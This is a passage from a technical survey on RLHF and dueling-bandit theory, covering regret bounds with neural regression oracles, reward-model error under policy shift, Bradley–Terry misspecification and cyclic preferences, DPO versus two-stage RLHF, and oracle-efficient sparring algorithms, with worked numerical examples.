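MinMaxDB's regret is at most √(5·K·T·Reg), where Reg bounds the oracle's total squared error. The √T rate requires Reg to stay nearly constant as T grows. If the network's mean squared error never falls below ε, Reg is at least εT, and the bound becomes at least

√(5·K·T·εT) = T·√(5Kε).

The guarantee then allows a regret of √(5Kε) in every round, however long the learner runs. Here ε is measured on advantages, which range from −1 to 1, so a typical error of 0.05 in probability is an error of 0.1 in advantage and gives ε = 0.1² = 0.01. With ten responses, the regret allowed per round is √0.5, or about 0.71. This makes the guarantee nearly vacuous, since the largest possible regret is 1 and a learner that chose uniformly at random would lose at most 0.9.

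| Typical error in probability | ε | Bound per round, K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 2 points | 0.0016 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 1 point | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 points | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The same substitution in Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB theorem gives a regret bound of about 4√(Kε) per round. For ten actions, scores between 0 and 1, and a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), the bound is 1.26, but the learner can lose at most 1 per round.

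These are worst-case bounds, and regret reaches this size only if the errors fall where they increase regret the most. Suppose nine of ten responses are equally good and the tenth, D, beats each of them 75% of the time. The network predicts correctly among the nine but predicts that D loses to each of them 75% of the time. With γ = 700, MinMaxDB may then draw D with a probability of only about 0.5%. D appears in about 1% of pairs, where the predicted advantage is off by 1, so the mean squared error is about 0.01. Yet regret is about 0.5 per round because the learner almost never shows the best response.

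For this to last 100,000 rounds, the network would have to keep predicting that D usually loses, even after training on about 1,000 comparisons involving D, of which D had won about 750, which would be a strange failure. If the errors are spread evenly, so that every predicted advantage is within 0.1 of the truth, the regret at γ = 700 is at most 5K/γ + 0.1, or 0.17 per round. The mean squared error can be 0.01 in both cases, so the average error is a poor guide to regret unless one also knows how the error is distributed over the responses.

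### Why training might fall short

Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of only three threshold units can reproduce a given set of labels. This matters most for algorithms that need the best function in a fixed class. An oracle that only has to predict well can use a bigger network, which is often much easier to fit, but this does not always help. Two-layer networks can represent intersections of many half-spaces, and Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2009 that no fast algorithm can learn every such intersection, whatever form its predictions take, if certain lattice problems from cryptography are hard. Both results concern instances built to be difficult, and neither implies that people's preferences between chatbot answers are of this kind.

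A more practical worry is that the data distribution changes during training. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how, when developers alternate between updating the reward model and the policy, the current policy generates the reward model's next training examples. Between updates, the reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on. If the new policy makes every response at most ten times as likely as before, every pair of responses becomes at most 100 times as likely, and the mean squared error can grow by up to the same factor. A root-mean-square error of half a percentage point may then become five points. Training can itself cause this increase, because it pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

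Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the shift in responses during training would remain a problem even with unlimited data from the starting model. The reward network that best fits the starting model's responses is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's responses. Their argument assumes that no network in the class matches the true preferences exactly. If one did, and the data covered all responses, that network would be best for both, and the shift would be a problem only because data are limited.

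Networks trained on a long series of changing tasks may gradually lose the ability to fit new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues documented it in 2024 for long sequences of supervised tasks. An online regression oracle runs this risk because the usual implementation takes a gradient step after each example and never reinitializes the network. FALCON can avoid it by training a new network from scratch at each of its few updates.

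### What speaks for trained networks

In practice, networks usually fit their training data. In *Icon²*, a 2025 paper on synthetic preference data, a Qwen2 model trained with DPO ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly when the responses came from prompts with opposing instructions. When the pairs came from the paper's own method, the model ranked 85% correctly after 600 steps. *Icon²* treats the 99% as a warning sign because the model may have found a superficial cue that separates the two kinds of response.

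High training accuracy is also the wrong goal when the verdicts are noisy. If the rewards in every pair differ by 1, a perfect predictor agrees with only 73% of Bradley–Terry verdicts, so a network that matches 99% of them has fitted the noise. These figures therefore show that gradient descent can reduce the training loss, which worst-case hardness had put in doubt, but not that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

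*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) derives an online regression error of order log T for very wide networks whose weights stay within a certain distance of their starting values. This rate cannot hold for noisy comparisons in general, because the bound measures the learner against networks that can fit every outcome exactly, including pure noise. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, any predictor has an expected squared error of at least 1/4 per round, so its error relative to those networks grows in proportion to T.

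The best argument that gradient-trained reward networks meet the oracle assumptions is that a regret bound requires accuracy only on the data the learner encounters. A network that fails on every satisfiability problem could still be an excellent oracle for questions about compound interest. Determining whether it is requires measuring its accuracy on those questions.

### Neural regression in bandits

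In 2023, Deb and colleagues tested neural networks with 100 hidden units as online regressors. They turned six classification datasets into bandit problems, in which the learner picks a class and scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. To imitate an adversary, they showed all classes equally often for the first 500 rounds, then every 500 rounds raised the share of the class on which the learner had been least accurate. On all six datasets, the regression-based method with logarithmic loss had lower regret, averaged over 20 runs, than every other neural method they tried.

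Because the classes shift, this tests the online requirement better than a fixed stream would. But the networks were far narrower than the theory requires and lacked the random output perturbation the proof relies on. The correct class also always scored 1, so the rewards lacked the kind of noise found in verdicts. The main results are given as regret rather than squared error, so a reader cannot tell whether the network predicted accurately or the exploration rule worked despite its errors. Anand and Liaw's 2025 tests used four of the same datasets, but they compared posterior samplers and also measured regret.

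### Errors on a newer policy's responses

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, come closest to measuring the quantity in the theorems. Their company built a reward model that gives the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, froze it, and used it to train the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps. They compared the reward model's probabilities with the answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy produced as it trained. They report finding no earlier measurement of a reward's calibration on a policy's own answers during training.

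The mean squared error was 0.077, compared with 0.106 for a judge that read its probabilities directly from the same underlying language model. Since an answer is either right or wrong, no noise inflates these figures, and a typical error is about 0.28 for the first model and 0.33 for the judge. If SquareCB chose among the eight answers the policy generated per problem, with an error of 0.077 on its choices, its bound would be 4√(8 × 0.077), or about 3.1 per round, which is about three times the largest possible regret.

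Training with the reward model still raised accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key. A random reward raised it by only 0.65 points. The regret bound does not apply to this training method, which averages over many answers, and errors unrelated to what the policy is learning probably cancel out. The reward model was less reliable on problems that the starting model mostly failed. It gave those answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The resulting policy scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key, a difference within the noise.

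This is one company's test of its own product, and it concerns correctness rather than preference. The reward model also stayed fixed, so the result shows how reliable a good network remains as the policy changes, but not how well a network learns during those changes.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed reward models trained on preferences through four rounds of retraining. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a reward model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers in place of human judges, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters trained on those comparisons. Most results cover eight random seeds. After one round, policies that had moved far from the original model scored below zero on the larger reward model. After four rounds, they stayed above zero if each round restarted the policy from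 the original model. The gap between the smaller and larger reward models narrowed with each round, although the gains levelled off after the third.

Retraining on data from newer policies helps, but it does not keep the error small everywhere. In every round, the mismatch between the two reward models rose again once the policy had moved far enough. Wolf and colleagues measured this mismatch by comparing the distributions of the two models' scores. Two models can have identical score distributions and still rank answers differently, so this measure cannot replace ε.

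Ackermann and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs from the current policy, but only in a toy problem where an action is a point in a square and the reward network has four hidden units. Accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, but recovered when they retrained the network on the old data with more weight on pairs that the new policy was likely to produce. For language models, they report win rates instead. On a summarization task, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6% with their method, averaged over three seeds.

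A more accurate reward model can account for little of that gain. In a separate run with one seed, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%, but keeping the old reward model and only moving the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy raised it to 67.5%. The reweighting was also very weak in the language model experiments, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001 to limit variance. A pair that the new policy was e^100 times less likely to produce still kept about 90% of its weight.

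Other experiments measure related quantities. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports reward models' accuracy on responses from the initial policy, before any shift. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to the newest policy's unlabelled responses and finds, over three seeds, that the policy then improves faster. Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much they improved a policy, while accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted improvement much better.

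### Refits and warm starts

A developer with new comparisons can refit the reward model from its initial weights or continue training from the current ones (a warm start). If loss of plasticity is a serious problem for reward models, refitting should work better than a warm start.

Asghari and colleagues tested both refitting and continued training. One of their baselines refits the reward model on all the data so far every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. Over 200,000 comparisons, it processes more than four times as many examples as a single pass would. Their own algorithm updates the reward model after every batch of 64 comparisons and never refits it. With uncertainty estimates added, this algorithm achieved the tenfold reduction in labels, so continued training did not prevent a very good result.

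Earlier online algorithms had collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy, without resetting the reward model, so the cause was probably in the policy update rather than a loss of plasticity in the reward model. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of a warm start, because the refitted version also restarts its policy and collects its data from a policy that may be 400 batches old.

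The remaining evidence is about the value network and the policy rather than the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value network that PPO uses to predict rewards and found no detectable effect: the win rate went from 59.6% to 60.0% in a single run. Wolf and colleagues started every reward model from the same base, so they did not test warm-starting it. They did test both approaches for the policy, and policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after over-optimizing a faulty reward model. They attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which is a different problem from a reward model that can no longer learn.

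The online theorems depend on a preference network's squared error on each pair its learner shows, measured before the network trains on that pair's verdict and summed over the run. The results of these experiments do not include this total. It is difficult to obtain with human judges because a single verdict gives little information about the underlying preference probability. The simulator that Asghari and colleagues use computes that probability exactly for every pair before drawing a verdict, so researchers could easily record the network's error without extra labels.

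The same run could test for loss of plasticity. Every 400 batches, researchers would refit a copy of the reward model from its initial weights on all the comparisons so far, then compare its error on the next batch with that of the continuously trained model. Both models would use the same pairs, so stale data could not explain a difference. Researchers should report errors on rarely shown responses separately, because a mistake like the one about D barely changes the average. With 16 candidate answers and a typical error of about half a percentage point, the theorem would guarantee regret below 0.1 per round. If the typical error were five points, the theorem would not explain good performance.

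## When the true preferences lie outside the model class

More data and better training bring a network closer to the best function in its class, but they cannot remove the error that results when the true preferences lie outside the class. Preferences lie outside the class when no reward function explains them, or when one does but the class does not contain it.

### No reward function, or a missing one

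The cyclic population has no reward function at all. Pooling different users can also break the Bradley–Terry model without creating a cycle. Suppose half of users give A a reward 3 higher than B, and B a reward 3 higher than C, while the other half are indifferent. Every user follows Bradley–Terry exactly. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each. Any Bradley–Terry reward function that fits both figures predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%.

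The learner needs a class of preference functions to fix this, because even a bigger reward network still gives each response a single number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a class that gives each response a vector and scores a pair with a formula that changes sign when the responses swap places. Two coordinates are enough for the cyclic population. If A, B and C are equally spaced on a circle of radius 0.89, the cross product of neighbouring vectors is 0.69, and σ(0.69) is the required 2/3. The sign change also provides the skew-symmetry that MinMaxDB needs.

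If a reward function exists but the class lacks it, a richer reward class is enough. This happens when rewards depend on features that a linear model omits, for example. Guarantees differ in which of these failures they tolerate:

| What the guarantee requires | Examples |
|---|---|
| A reward function, a known link curve and a class that contains the reward | FREEHAND, P2R, RPO, FGTS.CDB, XPO |
| A correct class of preference functions, and an option that beats or ties every other | PbOP, AURORA |
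| A correct class of preference functions, which may include cycles | MinMaxDB |
| No correct class, but a weaker benchmark | Sparring over a set of policies |

### How well Bradley–Terry describes real choices

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the strong transitivity that Bradley–Terry implies, in which A's win rate against C is at least as high as A's against B and B's against C. The paper rejects strong transitivity for nearly all the model and dataset combinations it examines, and argues that neither sampling noise nor prompt bias explains the result. Because language models made the choices, the finding applies most directly to datasets labelled by an AI judge. Preferences can also pass this test without following Bradley–Terry. The pooled population above passes, since 75% is more than 73%, but Bradley–Terry's prediction is off by 13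 percentage points.

The evidence is less direct for people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that cycles in human preferences arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. A user might choose between A and B on clarity, between B and C on accuracy, and between C and A on length.

Dudík and colleagues simulated clicks on results from 136 search rankers. Cycles were common, and the chance that one ranker beat all the others fell rapidly as they compared more rankers. But in over a million simulated preference matrices, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five rankers, and it usually contained only one or three. These results don't measure how far human raters' choices are from the nearest Bradley–Terry model, the distance a regret bound would require.

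Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, take the opposite view. They assume that people's intentions follow Bradley–Terry and that distraction or tampering then flips some labels. If a response should win with probability p and a label flips with probability e, the observed win rate is

(1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p).

If 10% of preference labels are flipped, a response whose reward is higher by 10 wins 90% of the time instead of 99.995%. A fit that ignores the flips would estimate the reward gap as 2.2. Their method estimates a separate flip probability, e, for each example from the responses' lengths, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap in implied reward. It gives a pair no weight in training when e is 0.5 and reverses the label's effect when e is higher.

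Labeling errors and truly cyclic preferences can produce the same data. If labels on the pair A and C flip more than half the time, a population with rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C appears to have a cycle. A developer therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether to correct the cycle or respect it. Asking annotators to reconsider those pairs with more time might help.

Pairwise verdicts can also hide disagreement completely. Suppose half of users rank the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with equal rewards. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the rest C, A, B, even though the response nobody ranks first is now A instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise data cannot in general identify such groups, and that researchers need rankings of at least three responses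 to do so.

### What a likelihood fit learns

When the model class is wrong, the result of a likelihood fit depends on which pairs people compared. In the cyclic population, equal numbers of comparisons for each pair give equal rewards for A, B and C. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B or between B and C, the fit ranks A highest and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although C actually beats A two times out of three. A different choice of pairs would rank B or C highest.

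With balanced data on one prompt, this failure is easy to detect. The best Bradley–Terry fit has an average log-loss of 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the true preference function. After about 300 comparisons, the total difference exceeds 16.8, the slack used earlier for a class of a million candidates. But a dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt cannot reveal a cycle within any prompt.

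DPO can go wrong even if Bradley–Terry holds. Its reward class consists of the log-ratios that the policy can express, so a restricted policy class also restricts the rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited data DPO picks the implied reward r in this class that minimizes

Σ n(a, b)·KL(true verdicts on a and b ‖ verdicts predicted by r),

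where n(a, b) is the number of comparisons between a and b. If the true reward is in the class, the weights n do not affect the answer. Otherwise they can reverse it.

Their example has three responses and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. With A, B and C in the roles of those responses, the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, starting from θ = 0. It can raise B only by lowering A. The true rewards are again 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the results are:

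| Method | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons per pair | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Best policy in the class for the true reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the third row, DPO correctly learns that B's reward is one unit above C's. The policy can represent this only if A's implied reward is one unit below C's, so training makes the model worse than when it started, and more data of the same kind does not help.

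Exploration is also affected, because an algorithm that selects pairs by their uncertainty changes the weights n. This is harmless under realizability, but under misspecification two exploration rules can lead to different policies even with unlimited data, and neither is guaranteed to find the best policy in the class. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the implied rewards can lie outside the policy's class. They report that it consistently outperforms DPO on held-out human preferences.

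Two-stage RLHF, which fits a separate reward model before it trains the policy, avoids this problem if the reward class is correct. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data, exact optimization and Bradley–Terry preferences:

| | Reward class correct | Reward class wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class correct | Equal | DPO at least as good |
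| Policy class wrong | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the classes |

When only the policy class is wrong, collecting new comparisons during training does not always close the gap, even with a sampling rule designed for online DPO. A wrong reward class is a realistic concern when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Shi, Song and colleagues cite a 2022 system whose reward model had 6 billion parameters and whose policy had 175 billion.

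*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) disputes the top-left entry, arguing that the methods are equivalent only if the starting model is good enough. The paper's condition fails, for example, if the starting model gives A 1% and B 99%, A's reward is one unit higher, and β is 1. The best penalized policy then produces A only 2.7% of the time. But the exact minimizer of the DPO loss does the same, because the reward–policy identity holds for any starting model that gives both responses some probability. The KL penalty keeps A's probability low under both methods. With β = 0.1, both would produce A 99.6% of the time.

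### How regret grows with the error of the class

Theorists often measure misspecification by ε, the largest error of the best function in the class. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) uses a less strict measure for bandits with scores. It takes the largest error over the available actions in each round, then the root mean square of these errors over rounds. If the best function is off by 0.5 on 1% of prompts and exact elsewhere, ε is 0.5 by the first measure and 0.05 by the second.

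For rewards that are approximately linear in d features, their regret is of order

d√T + ε·√d·T,

up to logarithmic factors. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average regret does not shrink to zero. They cite a matching lower bound, so this cost is unavoidable in general. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, the term amounts to 0.64 per round, ignoring constants. For K unrelated actions, √K replaces √d.

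The learner does not need to know ε, which generally cannot be estimated without knowing the true rewards. Earlier methods used a known ε to explore more cautiously when the model class fit the rewards poorly. Foster, Gentile and colleagues instead run several copies of an extended SquareCB and combine them with an algorithm that learns which copy to follow. According to *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021), the regret bound for a related method has a misspecification term of K^(2/5)·ε^(4/5)·T. For ten actions and ε = 0.01, that term is 0.063 per round, about twice the 0.032 in the √K bound.

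A short calculation gives a similar bound for comparisons. Suppose some function in the class is never off by more than ε in its predicted advantage. Its expected total squared error on the verdicts exceeds that of the true function by at most ε²T. The oracle's error exceeds that of this function by at most Reg. The oracle's total squared distance from the truth is therefore at most Reg + ε²T in expectation, and Saha and Krishnamurthy note that their theorem needs only a bound on this distance. Substituting it gives

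regret ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg) + √(5K)·ε·T.

The second term equals the extra regret calculated earlier for an inaccurate oracle with the same typical error. With ten responses and ε = 0.02, the exploration parameter γ levels off at about 707 instead of growing with T, so the learner never stops exploring. This calculation assumes that γ is set using a known ε.

Biased annotators increase regret in a similar way, through the ω term in the bound of Shi and colleagues. Adding more annotators stops helping once ω exceeds about √(T/M), where M is the number of annotators.

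### Competing with a set of policies

A learner can avoid the ε term by accepting a weaker benchmark. Best-response regret lets the opponent choose a new reply for every prompt. Dudík and colleagues instead fix a set of N policies, each of which maps prompts to responses, and compare the learner with the strongest single policy over all rounds. If a_t and b_t are the responses shown in round t, the regret is

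max over π of ½·Σ [P(π(x_t), a_t) + P(π(x_t), b_t)],

where P is the true advantage. A learner can always keep this policy regret small relative to T, with no assumption about the preferences. However, if every policy in the set is poor, low regret does not imply good responses.

Their statistically optimal method, sparring, runs two copies of Exp4.P against each other. Exp4.P is a bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy. The method's policy regret is of order √(K·T·log(N/δ)), even if an adversary chooses the prompts and preferences. But its time and memory grow in proportion to N, so it is infeasible for the toy network with 2^1000 settings.

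The tractable alternative separates exploration from exploitation:

1. For m rounds, the learner shows pairs chosen uniformly at random. It estimates the advantage of the chosen pair as K² times the verdict and records zero for every other pair. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy.
2. It uses them to simulate a game between two players who each choose policies. In every step, a policy-optimization oracle finds each player's best policy against the opponent's past choices, after adding random noise.
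3. It uses the average of the chosen policies for the remaining rounds.

Exploration adds up to m to the regret, and estimation error adds a term of order K·√(log(N/δ)/m) in each later round. Balancing the two contributions gives m, and therefore the regret, of order (K·T)^(2/3)·(log(N/δ))^(1/3).

With ten responses, a million policies, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the regret bound is about 119,000, compared with 13,000 for sparring with Exp4.P. The simulated game needs on the order of 84 billion oracle calls. These figures ignore constants, but they show that an oracle-efficient algorithm can still be far too slow to run.

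### The three-by-three barrier

For bandits with scores and independent rounds, researchers already have oracle-efficient algorithms with √T regret that do not assume realizability. Saha and Krishnamurthy explain why the usual proof does not carry over to comparisons. It requires estimates of every policy's regret that are accurate to within a factor of two, plus an error of c/√t after t rounds. Their counterexample has one prompt, three responses and these advantages, where ε is now a small positive number:

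| Advantage of the row over the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | ε |
| C | 0 | −ε | 0 |

The best reply to C is B, which gains only ε, so C is nearly optimal. To estimate C's regret, the learner has to compare it with B. Each such comparison adds 1/2 to the learner's regret, because A always beats B and ties with C.

With c = 1 and a million rounds, suppose one version has ε = 0.001 and a second has ε = 0.008. The required accuracy puts the estimate of C's regret between 0 and 0.003 in the first version and between 0.0035 and 0.017 in the second. These ranges do not overlap, so a learner with accurate estimates can tell the versions apart. But B beats C 50.05% of the time in the first and 50.4% in the second. Separating these figures by two standard errors takes about 82,000 comparisons and adds 41,000 to the regret, while √T is 1,000. If T grows to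 100 million, both values of ε shrink tenfold and the learner needs 8.2 million comparisons. The learner uses about 8% of its rounds on this pair whatever T is, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

This rules out a proof technique but not every algorithm. A learner that always shows A has zero regret without any information about how good C is. Sparring with Exp4.P achieves √T regret on this matrix. Saha and Krishnamurthy call the result a somewhat weak form of hardness and leave open whether an oracle-efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret without realizability.

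### Would the November 2026 result transfer?

The oracle-efficient algorithm that Banihashem and Hajiaghayi published in November 2026 achieves near-optimal √T regret for ordinary contextual bandits without realizability. Their theorem does not cover sparring between two copies of the algorithm, because it requires losses that are fixed in advance.

The proof's structure suggests that this obstacle may be surmountable. The proof uses a potential, roughly the expected score of the best policy after the algorithm adds noise. Its central inequality bounds the expected loss plus the change in this potential in a single round, given the past and any current loss function. The opponent's behaviour in one round of sparring defines such a function because it does not depend on the copy's own current draw. Dudík and colleagues rely on the same independence in their proof for Exp4.P.

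Banihashem and Hajiaghayi use the assumption of fixed losses when they add up the rounds and compare the total with the best policy in hindsight. If the opponent reacts to the past, the same steps appear to give a weaker guarantee, in which the comparison is with the policy that is best on average over the algorithm's random choices. This should still be enough for the copies' average play to approach a von Neumann winner. The proof also does not need an accurate regret estimate for every policy, so the three-by-three example does not block it.

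This argument is a conjecture. A full proof would also have to cover the noisy verdicts and the approximate, oracle-based version of the algorithm. Dudík and colleagues extended a guarantee from fixed to reactive losses for the players in their simulated game, but those players observe the loss of every action. In real sparring, a copy observes only the outcome for the response it chose, so its later choices depend on its own earlier draws.

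If the conjecture is true, it would answer the open question for independent prompts that the learner can sample, such as prompts from a large archive. But the new bound would fall below the T^(2/3) bound of Dudík and colleagues only after about 100 million comparisons, assuming ten responses and a million policies and ignoring constants.
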